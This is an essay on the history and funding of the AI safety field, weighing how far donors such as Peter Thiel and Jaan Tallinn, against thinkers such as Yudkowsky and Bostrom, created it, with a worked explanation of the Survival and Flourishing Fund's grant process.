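# Did wealthy donors create the AI safety field? The cases of Thiel, Tallinn, Musk and Moskovitz

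## What it means to say that someone created a field

AI safety is research and policy work on preventing serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Its oldest organisations date from the early 2000s, and a few people with fortunes from technology companies paid for much of their work and that of their successors. The best known are Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal; Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped build Skype; Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX; and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, who gives jointly with his wife, Cari Tuna. In some accounts, these donors created the field. Many insiders reply that thinkers created it, above all the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and that the money came later.

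Published histories differ in how much credit they give donors. In *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (2025), the journalist Keach Hagey credits a donor's relationship with launching the AI industry, not the field of AI safety. Some of the influence she describes also ran from Yudkowsky to Thiel, whose early AI investments Yudkowsky helped to shape. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field to Bostrom and Yudkowsky and mentions organised philanthropy only as an influence on its later path. In *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, Burden and colleagues (2023) trace the history through a series of authors, and funding becomes important only around the time of Bostrom's 2014 book.

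Much of this disagreement comes from the word "create". Someone who says that Thiel helped create AI safety and someone who says that Yudkowsky did may mean different contributions, and both may be right.

### The field and its vocabulary

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) use "field" to mean any recognisably cohesive community of researchers who inquire into the same subject. In that sense, a single prescient paper or a grant does not amount to a field. They also argue that AI safety should include every project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, including work on algorithmic bias, misinformation and privacy. They find that, in practice, many researchers and organisations use a narrower concept, in which safety means averting catastrophes from future systems.

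Whether the donors could have created the field depends on which concept of it one uses. Research on the social harms of algorithms grew out of older traditions, as *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) recounts, so none of the four could have created the field in the broad sense. The claim could be true only of the narrower field that grew from concern about systems more capable than people. Even there, *Studying People to Study AI* traces the intellectual roots to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, but dates the field's formal organisation to the mid-2010s, when the largest donors arrived. The field's boundary has also kept moving, so whoever created the field of 2005 did not create everything it now covers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), to which more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, lists research on cyberattacks, sexual abuse imagery and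 the mental health of chatbot users among its priorities.

The ideas behind AI safety are older than the name. In *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy dates the phrase "AI Safety" to 2010 and credits himself with it, but Yudkowsky had published a long treatise on "Friendly AI" in 2001. A search for the first person to fund something called AI safety would therefore miss about a decade of relevant giving.

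AI alignment is the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. Researchers disagree about how much this involves. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) distinguishes several concepts of alignment. Under one of them, an AI is aligned if it does what people want, so improving alignment just means making the AI carry out tasks more reliably. Companies that sell products have good reason to fund that work without philanthropists. But in 2000 there was no obvious customer for work on keeping control of a system more capable than its overseers, so a donor who paid for it has a better claim to have mattered.

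An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Burden and colleagues use "AI existential safety" for the effort to stop AI from posing such risks. Most of the early giving had this aim.

The rationalist and effective altruism communities, which overlap, supplied many of the field's workers and some of its money. The rationalist community is the network around the website LessWrong and Yudkowsky's essays, the core of which are called the Sequences. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, a scholarly chapter by Campos and Schiff, traces the community's emergence in the late 2000s to transhumanism, a movement that welcomes the prospect of a "post-human" future. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good, got its name in 2011 and has since directed much money and many people to AI safety.

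### Four senses of "create"

To create a field can mean any of these:

- to originate its ideas, as the British mathematician I. J. Good did in 1965 when he reasoned that a machine cleverer than any person could design a still cleverer one;
- to found its institutions, as Yudkowsky did in 2000 when he and two others, Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel, set up the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit for his work;
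- to pay for its growth, as Musk did in 2015 when he gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a young nonprofit concerned with existential risk;
- to win it public and academic standing, as the organisers of a conference in Puerto Rico did in January 2015.

Several people share credit for the ideas. Good called his runaway process an "intelligence explosion" and added the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The science fiction writer and computer scientist Vernor Vinge drew on Good in 1993 and named human extinction as a possible result. According to Burden and colleagues, Yudkowsky and Bostrom made these speculations more rigorous in the 2000s with tools from decision theory, the formal study of rational choice. A donor who pays a thinker's salary during such work makes the ideas more likely to appear. That is a real contribution,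 but it counts as payment, and calling it origination would blur the distinction that the insiders insist on most.

The founding of an institution is easier to date, but the date can mislead. The Singularity Institute, renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, did not start out as a safety organisation in the present sense. According to the online chronology *Timeline of AI safety*, its tax filings from 2000 to 2006 gave its purpose as creating a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Campos and Schiff say that it first aimed to speed up the arrival of AI more capable than people, and began work on countering the dangers in 2005. Burden and colleagues find it unclear exactly when its aim changed. The founders always had safety in view to some extent, since "Friendly" meant benevolent towards humanity, but a donor in 2001 was funding a project to build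 the kind of AI that later staff worked to make safe.

Donors can pay for a field to grow only if some of it already exists. Such spending is usually called field-building, and it covers fellowships, courses, conferences and new organisations. *Foundations Seek to Advance A.I. for Good*, an article in the *Chronicle of Philanthropy*, reports Musk's 2015 gift and the majority support that Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that Moskovitz and Tuna mainly fund, gave to the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit. (Open Philanthropy has called itself Coefficient Giving since November 2025.) Campos and Schiff consider the importance of Open Philanthropy's money difficult to overstate. They add that it let the grantmaker express its own strategic preferences through the organisations it supported, which is a stronger claim than that it funded their work. A large funder can decide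 which existing ideas researchers are paid to work on, and over ten years this may change what researchers in the field believe, even if the funder contributes no original ideas about AI.

A famous person can give a field standing without donating any money. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) calls the Puerto Rico conference a landmark event in the promotion of safe and beneficial AI. Burden and colleagues suggest that publicity from Bill Gates and Musk praising Bostrom's book may have helped bring about the later surge in research and funding. Their caution is warranted, because rapid progress in machine learning was also drawing attention to AI in those years. Yampolskiy wrote in 2016 that the field was becoming mainstream, after people had at first dismissed it as science fiction or pseudoscience. Musk contributed both his name and his money within about a year, so it is hard to tell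 which did more.

Writers often imply an answer to whether donors created the field through their choice of words. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) says that AI safety has "attracted interest" from philanthropic organisations, which implies that the field existed before the donors took an interest. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a much more hostile paper, adopts a description of AI safety as a community with shared commitments and methods and "overlapping funding networks", which leaves open whether the funding produced the commitments or followed them. Neither phrase is evidence of whether donors created the field.

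### The order of events

Most of the dates below are in *Timeline of AI safety*; Campos and Schiff supply the one for DeepMind.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1965 | I. J. Good's paper "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" (formal publication in 1966) |
| 1993 | Vernor Vinge's essay "The Coming Technological Singularity" |
| 2000 | Singularity Institute |
| 2005 | Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford |
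| 2010 | DeepMind, an AI company |
| 2014 | Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* |
| January 2015 | Puerto Rico conference |
| 2015 | OpenAI, at first a nonprofit AI laboratory |
| 2015 to 2017 | Open Philanthropy's first large grants for AI safety |

Because the table leaves out small donations, it appears to favour the insiders, with ideas coming first, then institutions, then large sums. Campos and Schiff write that the sector began "modestly" with a small group of private donors, and *Timeline of AI safety* names Thiel and Tallinn as key funders from 2000 to 2012. The field therefore had some donor money for much of the period when its institutions were young and Yudkowsky and Bostrom were writing their early work.

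### The counterfactual test

Even a complete list of dates would show only who came first. To judge whether a person or donation mattered, we have to compare what happened with what would have happened without them. Effective altruists apply this counterfactual test to their own grants, and Campos and Schiff explain it with a researcher called Alice. If Alice receives a grant for a line of research, the grant's effect is only the difference between how far that research gets with the money and how far it would have got without it. Otherwise, the money might have gone to Bob, or Alice might have worked on something else. If ten other teams were already pursuing the same question, one of them might have found her results anyway.

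Under this test, a later donor can deserve more credit than an earlier one. Suppose a new institute needs $200,000 to open, and one donor gives all of it, but two friends of the founder would have given the same sum a month later. The donor's gift only made the institute open a month sooner. Now suppose that ten years later the institute costs $2 million a year, its main backer withdraws, and every foundation it approaches refuses to help. If a new donor covers the gap, she saves an institute that would otherwise have closed.

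An early donor may equally be irreplaceable. Campos and Schiff note that the first funders of work on extreme AI risk had to choose people and teams without the usual signals of quality, because the subject had no curriculum, degrees or record of success. Few foundations give money without those signals. If a project has only one willing backer, a small donation can make more difference than a large one made after the subject has become respectable and other funders are competing to support it.

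The test applies to blame as well as credit. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI. Critics within the movement say that the money contributed substantially to OpenAI's success and so sped up the development of dangerous systems. Defenders answer that OpenAI would otherwise have found other funders or raised money a little sooner, so the grant changed little about the pace of AI and may have bought some influence over its safety. This defence is reasonable, but a donor who accepts it must also ask whether the work he is proud of funding would have found other money. The answer can differ between cases, because an ambitious AI laboratory with famous backers could probably have found another $30 million in 2017, whereas a small nonprofit with an unfashionable theory might have found nothing.

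The test has a known difficulty when several people are each willing to do the whole job. If two donors would both have paid the full cost of an institute, removing either one changes nothing, so the test credits neither, even though the institute would have closed if neither had paid. It therefore helps to apply the test to the group as well as to each member. Thiel and Tallinn might each have been able to replace the other in some year, but things could have gone very differently if no rich technologist had cared about the subject.

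The test applies to thinkers too. The legal scholar Richard Posner discussed the risks of advanced AI at some length in a 2004 book, and MIRI itself later judged that his analysis seemed independent of Bostrom and Yudkowsky, though it agreed with many of their basic points. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, had raised similar concerns in 1960. So somebody would probably have stated the core worry without Bostrom or Yudkowsky, the two men insiders usually name. It is less clear that anybody else would have spent years gathering a community around it, since no comparable community formed around Posner's book.

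Nobody can rerun the history, so the evidence on whether a donor created a field is always indirect. The share of a budget that one donor supplied is the easiest figure to find, but taken alone it exaggerates the donor's influence, because it omits others who would have funded the work. It is more informative alongside records of who else had refused, what the recipients did in years when money ran short, and whether similar work appeared in places the donor never funded.

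## Peter Thiel and the Singularity Institute

The case for Thiel as a creator of AI safety rests almost entirely on his gifts to the Singularity Institute. Hagey describes them in *The Optimist* (2025), her book about OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, and her article on Thiel and Yudkowsky is an excerpt from it. Thiel spoke to her for the book, according to Kirkus Reviews' *The Optimist* (2025), so she may be relying partly on his memory. In her account, Thiel started funding the institute in 2005. A year later, he and Yudkowsky joined Ray Kurzweil, a futurist who had written a bestselling book on the singularity, to create the Singularity Summit, a conference at Stanford University.

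Her larger claim is about the AI industry. DeepMind was one of Thiel's early investments, and she thinks his conversations with Altman about its progress helped lead to OpenAI. All of this could be true even if Thiel did little to make AI safe.

Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is ‘Someone Like’ This AI Doomer* calls Thiel at least partly responsible for Yudkowsky's career. It also takes Hagey's account to mean that Thiel helped Yudkowsky get his start in AI research. The second claim goes too far, because Yudkowsky had been running a research programme of sorts for five years before Thiel gave anything.

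### The institute before Thiel

The institute that Yudkowsky set up with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel (later Sabine Atkins) began accepting donations in April 2001, when it received tax-exempt status, according to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. That summer it started work on Flare, a programming language meant for building AI, but cancelled the project in 2003.

By then Yudkowsky had given up the assumption that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, would naturally follow human morality. In 2004 he published "Coherent Extrapolated Volition", a proposal for aligning such a system with human values. The institute hired an executive director, Tyler Emerson, that year. In February 2005 it moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area, about ten months before Thiel's first recorded gift.

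The Atkinses were probably the institute's main backers in these years, but the evidence is indirect. *SIAI* (2011), a LessWrong user's analysis of the institute's tax filings for 2002 to 2009, reports that the institute paid Yudkowsky through research grants from 2002 to 2005. According to the filings, no public funds went into these grants because he was also an officer. The money presumably came from private backers close to the institute, and the Atkinses, as co-founders, are the obvious candidates. Neither appears in MIRI's *Top Contributors*, but that list includes only donors who gave $5,000 or more and wished to be recognised.

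Whoever paid, the sums were small. At the end of 2004 the institute had about $32,000.

### How much Thiel gave

Thiel's first recorded gift was an offer to match other people's donations, up to $100,000, from 20 December 2005 to 19 February 2006. The drive could therefore raise $200,000, about six times what the institute had held a year earlier. Thiel joined the institute's board of advisers a week before the drive ended.

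The best figure for how much of the institute's budget Thiel later provided comes from an interview in February 2011. Holden Karnofsky (2011), a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, asked the staff about their work and its cost, and published his notes. The table compares their answers with the tax filings and MIRI's own total.

| Period | From Thiel | The institute's finances |
|---|---|---|
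| December 2005 to February 2006 | Up to $100,000 in matching funds | About $32,000 in hand at the end of 2004 |
| 2007 | $125,000 | $323,000 from three large donors, including Thiel |
| The year before February 2011 | $250,000 | Income of $500,000 to $700,000; expenses of about $500,000 |
| All years | $1,627,000 | |

In the last of the dated periods, Thiel supplied roughly 36% to 50% of the institute's income, according to estimates given in conversation. Even the lower figure is a large share for one person. His gift was enough to cover the salaries of all four full-time employees, which totaled about $226,000, including $80,000 for Yudkowsky.

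Thiel's giving stood out less in 2007, when Robert Zahra gave $123,000, almost as much as Thiel, and Brian Cartmell gave $75,000. Live Forever Club's *Thiel Foundation* credits Thiel with half of a $400,000 matching fund in May 2007, or $200,000. He may have paid this pledge over more than one year, but the tax filings are better evidence of what the institute received in 2007.

Thiel's dated gifts add up to no more than $475,000. If MIRI's total for the Thiel Foundation also includes his personal gifts, more than $1.1 million came in other years. He seems to have stopped giving before 2018. Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?*, a profile from that winter, already reported the foundation's total as $1.6 million, and MIRI now lists the foundation among past contributors. Open Philanthropy later gave MIRI about ten times as much.

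Thiel also supported people around the institute. According to *Thiel on AI & Racing with China* (2024), a LessWrong post, he funded a group called Leverage Research for many years, and his fellowship programme for young people included several from the LessWrong circle. In 2012 he put $500,000 into MetaMed, a medical research company co-founded by Michael Vassar, the institute's former president. None of this was AI safety work, but it may have helped keep the social network together.

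### What the gifts paid for

Donations to the institute rose from 2006, which *SIAI* attributes to new large donors. With more money, the institute ran conferences, started a summer intern programme in 2008, and in 2009 began a Visiting Fellows Program that brought in students and other newcomers. Yudkowsky launched LessWrong in February 2009 and finished the Sequences that April.

Unusually direct evidence shows that the institute's donors paid for the Sequences. In the comments on *SIAI Fundraising* (2011), an earlier draft of the same financial analysis, the author quoted the institute's 2009 tax filing, which listed $83,934 of expenses beside an entry on Yudkowsky's completion of the essays. Yudkowsky had assumed that his normal salary "must've been put down as payment for the Sequences". Whatever the accounting, he wrote them while the institute employed him. Thiel was one of its largest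 donors at the time, so he paid part of the cost of the essays that the rationalist community formed around. I. J. Good didn't need a patron to develop his ideas, but it is hard to write a daily series of essays for several years without an income.

This is the strongest evidence for the claim in Gizmodo. Thiel helped pay Yudkowsky's salary during the years when Yudkowsky was finding most of his readers, though Thiel did not start his career.

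### The Singularity Summits

The Summits are the one institution Thiel can claim to have co-founded. The first took place at Stanford on 13 May 2006, and the institute held one every year until 2012, in the Bay Area or New York. Speakers discussed the future of AI and other subjects that interested futurists. Admission was free until 2008. The 2007 Summit cost about $102,000. By 2010, ticket sales and sponsors brought in slightly more than the institute spent on the event, so the Summits could continue without Thiel's help.

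It is hard to judge how much the Summits improved AI safety's reputation. *SIAI* says they mattered a great deal, because press coverage made strange ideas more familiar, and experts who feared social condemnation would then be more willing to work on them. Karnofsky was more skeptical. He told the staff that many impressive people had a loose connection with the institute, for instance as Summit speakers, but that few of them explicitly endorsed its mission or its ability to carry it out.

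The staff answered that their two biggest endorsers were probably Thiel and Jaan Tallinn. Karnofsky replied that he already knew about Thiel, but that a conversation with Tallinn might help change his mind. So the institute was using Thiel's name as a credential, but Karnofsky had already taken it into account and was not persuaded. His opinion mattered more than most because he later ran Open Philanthropy.

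Yudkowsky's work had also begun to gain academic recognition. In December 2009 the third edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, mentioned Friendly AI and Yudkowsky for the first time. There is no sign that Thiel was involved.

The Summits did not become a lasting part of the field. Singularity University, an education company, acquired them in December 2012, and the institute turned towards mathematical research. Some supporters welcomed the sale because it let the staff concentrate on safety, which suggests they saw the Summits as something of a distraction.

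### DeepMind

Thiel's connection with the institute had a larger effect on the AI industry. By Hagey's account, Yudkowsky inspired one of the co-founders of DeepMind, founded in 2010, and helped the company reach Thiel. *Thiel on AI & Racing with China* describes Thiel as a major investor in DeepMind. He later pledged money to OpenAI as well. If Hagey is right, DeepMind reached Thiel with help from an AI adviser he had gained by donating to a small nonprofit.

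It would be odd to count this as creating AI safety. DeepMind's purpose was to build AI, and Thiel invested in it, whereas he could expect no financial return from the institute. The introduction also seems inconsistent with what the institute's staff told Karnofsky in February 2011. They said they were reluctant to publish or sell inventions useful for building general AI, since these could be dangerous and work directly against their mission. A company with money and talented engineers could plausibly speed up the development of such systems more than a paper from a small nonprofit could.

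### What Thiel says he was funding

Thiel has described his motives in talks and interviews, and he does not claim to have founded AI safety. The fullest account is from a talk at the Oxford Union, a debating society, which a blogger transcribed in *Peter Thiel’s second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023). Thiel recalled that the people he met in this circle around 2003 were generally hopeful. They thought a computer smarter than any person would be somewhat dangerous, and that they would have to work hard to make it friendly and "aligned with humans". He remembered the institute as "accelerationist", in favor of faster progress with a little care.

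By 2015, when Thiel met people from the group again, they no longer seemed to him to be pushing AI forward as fast, and he compared them to "some kind of escapist Burning Man camp". He thought that they had moved from transhumanism to something Luddite. He took an April 2022 post by Yudkowsky as the final confirmation. In it Yudkowsky announced a "Death with Dignity" strategy, arguing that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem and could at best die with slightly more dignity.

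A speaker biography from SMU, a university in Texas, fits this account. Written in 2012 or later, it describes Thiel as funding the institute's "artificial intelligence research" and does not use the word safety. It lists the institute among several causes he supported, along with press freedom, human rights and seasteading (building independent communities at sea).

Thiel's memory of the early years is fairly accurate, since a donor could reasonably have read the purpose in the institute's first tax filings as a plan to build something. But the stated purpose changed while he was still giving. In May 2007 it became "developing safe, stable, and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence". By 2010 it included helping to create a research community focused on safe AI and improving humanity's chances of surviving new technology.

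The $250,000 in the table came at about that time. When Karnofsky interviewed them, the staff said their mission was to make sure friendly AI came before unfriendly AI. They still hoped to build friendly AI themselves one day, and thought this could cost several million dollars a year once they had the right team and theory. Thiel was therefore funding an organisation that openly considered AI dangerous and wanted to build a safe version, and nobody seems to have misled him about either.

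Thiel objects to the later wish to slow AI down. In an August 2024 interview with the podcaster Joe Rogan, quoted in *Thiel on AI & Racing with China*, he said that he disliked both effective altruists and Luddites but thought that "this time around they are winning the arguments". He suggested that the AI companies' story of a happy future was more likely to be propaganda. But he thought that global governance of computing power, which some people propose as a remedy, "sounds even worse". He expected governments to regulate or outlaw AI, and compared its critics to the climate activist Greta Thunberg.

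A year later he named Yudkowsky in the same role. According to Gizmodo, which relies on recordings that the *Washington Post* obtained, Thiel said in a September 2025 lecture that the Antichrist of the 21st century would be a Luddite who wanted to stop all science, "someone like Greta or Eliezer". In his reading of the Bible, the Antichrist can be a system as well as a person. He fears a world government that wins power by promising "peace and safety" and then brings stagnation, and he sees AI as the main exception to a long slowdown in technology. By 2025 Yudkowsky was calling for an international treaty to stop the race to superintelligence, which is close to what Thiel fears.

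### Credit for something he did not want

Thiel now condemns the AI safety field, but in one sense he can clearly still have helped create it, because his later regret does not change who paid Yudkowsky's salary in 2010. A donor who provides half of an institute's income has paid for much of its work, whatever he hoped it would do.

A second problem with using Thiel's disavowal as a defence is that the part of the field he disowns is the campaign to slow AI down. He remembers the attempt to make AI friendly, which later became alignment research, as among the things he supported. An alignment researcher today who wants powerful AI soon, provided it is safe, is doing something close to what Thiel says he was paying for. So it would be wrong to say that he funded all of AI safety by accident.

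His intentions matter more for claims about influence. Thiel is a poor example for people who suspect that rich donors shaped AI safety to suit their own beliefs. The institute moved towards caution while he was a major donor, and moved further that way after he lost touch with it. He may never have tried to steer it, in which case his gifts show only that a donor who asks for little gets little control. Even so, they count against the idea that a large donor's money decides what recipients think.

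Yudkowsky also began with the aim of bringing about advanced AI, but he changed that purpose himself, through his own arguments, most of which he had begun to make before he had Thiel's support. The change therefore shouldn't count against him as much as it does against Thiel. For the same reason, Thiel has no good claim to have originated the ideas. Yudkowsky's papers on Friendly AI and extrapolated human values came out between 2001 and 2004, and none of Thiel's public remarks adds a new argument about how to make AI safe.

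Thiel has only a slightly better claim to have founded institutions, since he arrived five years after the Singularity Institute began and the Summit he helped to start is no longer part of the field. He may have given the institute some standing among technologists, although Karnofsky's reaction suggests that this standing did not extend far beyond them. His remaining contribution was to pay for growth, and its size depends on what would have happened without him.

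### The institute without Thiel

*SIAI Fundraising* says that without Thiel's initial support the institute could not have offered the services it did by 2011. The final analysis omits that statement but still expresses concern about the institute's "heavy reliance on major donor support". The concern is reasonable, because without Thiel's $250,000, income in the year before February 2011 would have been between $250,000 and $450,000, against expenses of about $500,000. The final analysis also says that the institute's reserves would not cover a full year of operation.

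But the institute would probably have made cuts before closing over a deficit of $50,000 to $250,000. The staff could have dropped the fellows programme, which cost about $15,000 a month, or replaced some of the money. In the winter of 2010 to 2011, Tallinn and another donor, Edwin Evans, offered to match donations up to $125,000. The institute had also survived a severe loss before. In 2009 it discovered that a former contractor had stolen $118,803, nearly as much as Thiel gave in 2007. The staff told Karnofsky that they had no immediate plans for more funding, so by then a lack of money was not holding them back.

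It is harder to imagine a replacement for Thiel in 2006. The institute had little money and no conference, and conventional philanthropists had few reasons to trust it. Even in 2011, when it had far more to show, Karnofsky accepted many of its controversial premises but still doubted that it had the right team or approach. But in 2006 the institute had just moved to a region full of rich people who liked unusual technical ideas. One commenter on *SIAI Fundraising* suspected that it would never have won Thiel's support if it had stayed in Atlanta. If the move made it possible to find Thiel, it might also have helped the institute find another donor, perhaps a year or two later and for a smaller sum. Zahra's and Cartmell's gifts in 2007 show that others were willing to give, but Thiel's example may have encouraged them, and nobody knows how many of the people who answered his matching offer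 would have given anyway.

Without Thiel's money, Yudkowsky would very likely have gone on writing. He was already committed to the subject and had written his main early papers on grants from an institute with a tiny budget. The institute would more likely have lost the first Summits and some of its staff, and it might have had to wait several years before bringing in students. This could have mattered more than the size of the donations suggests, because the institute recruited many of its visiting fellows from LessWrong readers who had first heard of it there. A weaker institute in 2009 might have had fewer places for them, even if Yudkowsky's essays had appeared on time.

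## Jaan Tallinn, donor and co-founder

By 2018, Jaan Tallinn had given MIRI less than half as much as Thiel had. But he had co-founded two lasting existential-risk organisations, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge University and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) near Boston. This makes him the best example of a donor who both founded and funded AI safety institutions.

Journalists credit Tallinn mainly for his efforts. Jeremy Kahn wrote in the *Fortune* profile *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity* (2020) that Tallinn had "arguably done the most" of any technology investor to address the threat. This may be true, but somebody else could still have identified the threat. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023) describes him as one of the first rich technologists to embrace the idea that AI could threaten humanity, which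 implies that the idea already existed.

Tallinn invested in DeepMind because he was already worried about AI. Kahn also wrote that the investment first made him worry, which mistakes his motive for a consequence. DeepMind began in 2010, and Tallinn had sought out Yudkowsky by March 2009.

### How Tallinn came to the subject

In 2007, Tallinn was looking for something to do after Skype when he came across "Staring into the Singularity", an online essay by Yudkowsky. According to Popular Science, he wrote a program to collect Yudkowsky's other writings, more than 1,000 pieces, and put them in order on his phone. He spent most of a year reading them, then emailed Yudkowsky to say that preparing for AI more capable than people was "one of the top tasks for humanity". They talked for four hours at a café near San Francisco airport. Afterwards Tallinn wrote the Singularity Institute a cheque for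 $5,000.

Semafor reports that he was a sceptic until this meeting. The email suggests that the reading had already persuaded him of the main point, though the conversation may have settled his remaining doubts.

Tallinn was a reader of the field's early ideas, not their originator. At EA Global (2018), an effective altruism conference, he credited I. J. Good with the idea that persuaded him most, the intelligence explosion. He said he had read about it on Overcoming Bias, the blog where Yudkowsky published before he started LessWrong.

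Thiel's money may have played a small part in this, since it helped pay Yudkowsky while he wrote some of the pieces Tallinn read. But the essay that caught Tallinn's attention, "Staring into the Singularity", did not depend on any donor, because Yudkowsky first wrote it in 1996, four years before the institute existed.

Tallinn's early gifts were modest. By 2018, he had given MIRI more than $600,000 and the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's centre at Oxford, more than $310,000. He was spreading his money across 11 organisations with different approaches to AI safety, hoping one might work.

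### Cambridge

In 2011, Tallinn shared a taxi in Copenhagen with Huw Price, a philosopher who would soon hold a chair at Cambridge. Price recalls in the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen* that Tallinn thought himself as likely to die in an accident involving AI as from heart disease or cancer. The two men founded the centre at Cambridge in 2012 with the astronomer Martin Rees. The announcement of *Existential Risk* (2014), a lecture the three gave together, describes them as "a philosopher, an astronomer, and an entrepreneur".

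Tallinn provided the first funding, close to $200,000. Price and Rees had academic positions, without which it would have been hard to set up a centre inside an old university. Rees had already warned about threats to civilisation in a 2003 book, so Tallinn did not introduce him to the subject.

Price seems to have needed Tallinn to persuade him that existential risk mattered. The Berggruen Institute's biography *Huw Price* also traces his interest in the subject to a chance encounter with Tallinn. Tallinn said at EA Global that Price had heard the arguments many times before but took them seriously only when someone with a reputation for practical work in software did. Price mentions that when he took Tallinn to dinner at Trinity College, colleagues queued to shake the hand of a man who had helped build Skype.

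By 2018, the centre had about 20 researchers, who studied climate change, nuclear war and biological weapons as well as AI. Tallinn told Popular Science that the other subjects were "really just gateway drugs", which might draw in people who would then stay to work on AI. Price and Rees may well have cared about the other risks for their own sake, and a university was probably more willing to accept a centre with a wider remit. The wider remit also appealed to other funders. The Templeton World Charity Foundation supported Price's work there, so the centre did not have to rely on Tallinn the way the Singularity Institute had relied on a few private donors.

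### The Future of Life Institute

Tallinn had a less distinctive role at the Future of Life Institute (FLI), where he was one of five co-founders. They announced it in May 2014 as a hub on the US east coast for people who cared about existential risk. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the effort. The other three were Meia Chita-Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre and Victoria Krakovna. FLI's *Our people* page has since listed Tegmark as "Founder and Chair" and Tallinn as a board member.

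Four of the founders could therefore have started something similar without Tallinn, and the one in charge was a scientist. Tallinn's name and contacts probably helped a young organisation, but Musk gave most of the money for its best-known early programme, the 2015 research grants.

### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund works

Most donors on Tallinn's scale hire staff to choose their grants, but Tallinn first relied on the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), where the mathematician Andrew Critch played a large part in making grants from his donations. BERI later handed this work over, and since 2019 much of Tallinn's money has gone through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Critch, Tallinn and Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind LessWrong, developed the fund's procedure, the "S-process" (short for "simulation process").

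A round works roughly as follows:

1. Groups apply. A "speculator", whom Tallinn or an adviser to the fund has chosen, decides whether to give each group an early grant. A group that gets one can be sure that the round will consider it.
2. Tallinn and the organisers choose a panel of recommenders, who read the applications. For each group, a recommender states how much good the first dollar would do, how much money the group could receive before another dollar did no good, and how the value falls between these points.
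3. The recommenders discuss their figures and revise them.
4. Tallinn rates the recommenders in the same way. He states how much he values letting each of them direct a first dollar, and how quickly that value falls as the same person directs more.
5. Software then hands out the money in steps of $1,000. At each step it picks the recommender to whom Tallinn would most like to give the next $1,000, and sends the money to the group that this recommender values most. It lowers the values accordingly and repeats the step.
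6. Tallinn can adjust the results before making the grants.

Suppose two recommenders, Mara and Jonas, are evaluating two groups, A and B, and the software hands out $400,000 in steps of $100,000. Mara values the first dollar to A at 30 points, and the value of each further dollar falls steadily, reaching zero at $1 million. Jonas thinks A is worthless. Both value the first dollar to B at 20 points, with the value falling to zero at $2 million. If Tallinn trusts them equally, they take turns allocating the $100,000 steps.

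| Step | Recommender | Value of the next dollar to A | Value of the next dollar to B | Grant goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mara | 30 | 20 | A |
| 2 | Jonas | 0 | 20 | B |
| 3 | Mara | 27 | 19 | A |
| 4 | Jonas | 0 | 19 | B |

Each group receives $200,000. The S-process gives A half the money because one person strongly believes in A. If the software had averaged the two opinions instead, the first dollar to A would have been worth only 15 points. Another dollar to B would still have been worth 17 points after B had received $300,000, so B would have got all the money.

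Now suppose that Tallinn trusts Mara more. He values her first dollar at 10 points and Jonas's at 5, with both values falling to zero at $500,000. Mara's value falls from 10 to 8, 6 and then 4, which is below Jonas's 5, so she directs the first three steps before Jonas gets one. She gives all three to A, which she still values at 24 points after $200,000. A ends up with $300,000 and B with $100,000, though neither recommender has changed their opinion of the groups.

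### Who sets the agenda

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) confirms that the process favours groups that at least one recommender is excited about. For example, the three recommenders on a panel concerned with freedom directed $1,561,000 to MIRI, while the six on the main panel directed only $46,000. A simulated recommender, which averaged everybody's opinions, gave it nothing. The main panel's figure is probably lower because two of its members, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, lead MIRI, and the fund's rules have barred recommenders from funding groups where they have a conflict of interest. Even so, an ordinary vote would probably have left MIRI with much less. The total of $1,607,000 was almost as much as Thiel had given MIRI in total, though most of it depended on MIRI raising matching donations.

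For this reason, Tallinn's own preferences do not determine every grant. A recommender can fund a group that he has never heard of or that the rest of the panel dislikes. In 2025, at least two recommenders publicly disowned the recommendation to give a grant to a company called Ovelle Bio, but the company still appeared on the final list.

Tallinn helps to choose the recommenders, gives applicants a statement of his priorities and decides how much to trust each member of the panel. According to *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations*, funders always have the final say. In 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) expected its freedom panel to direct between $2 million and $4 million, but the panel directed about $14 million. A parallel panel on fairness had the same expected budget and directed only $1.8 million. Tallinn may have trusted the freedom panel more, or the fairness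 panel may have seen fewer good uses for money. Either way, the process allowed his funding to differ greatly from the plan.

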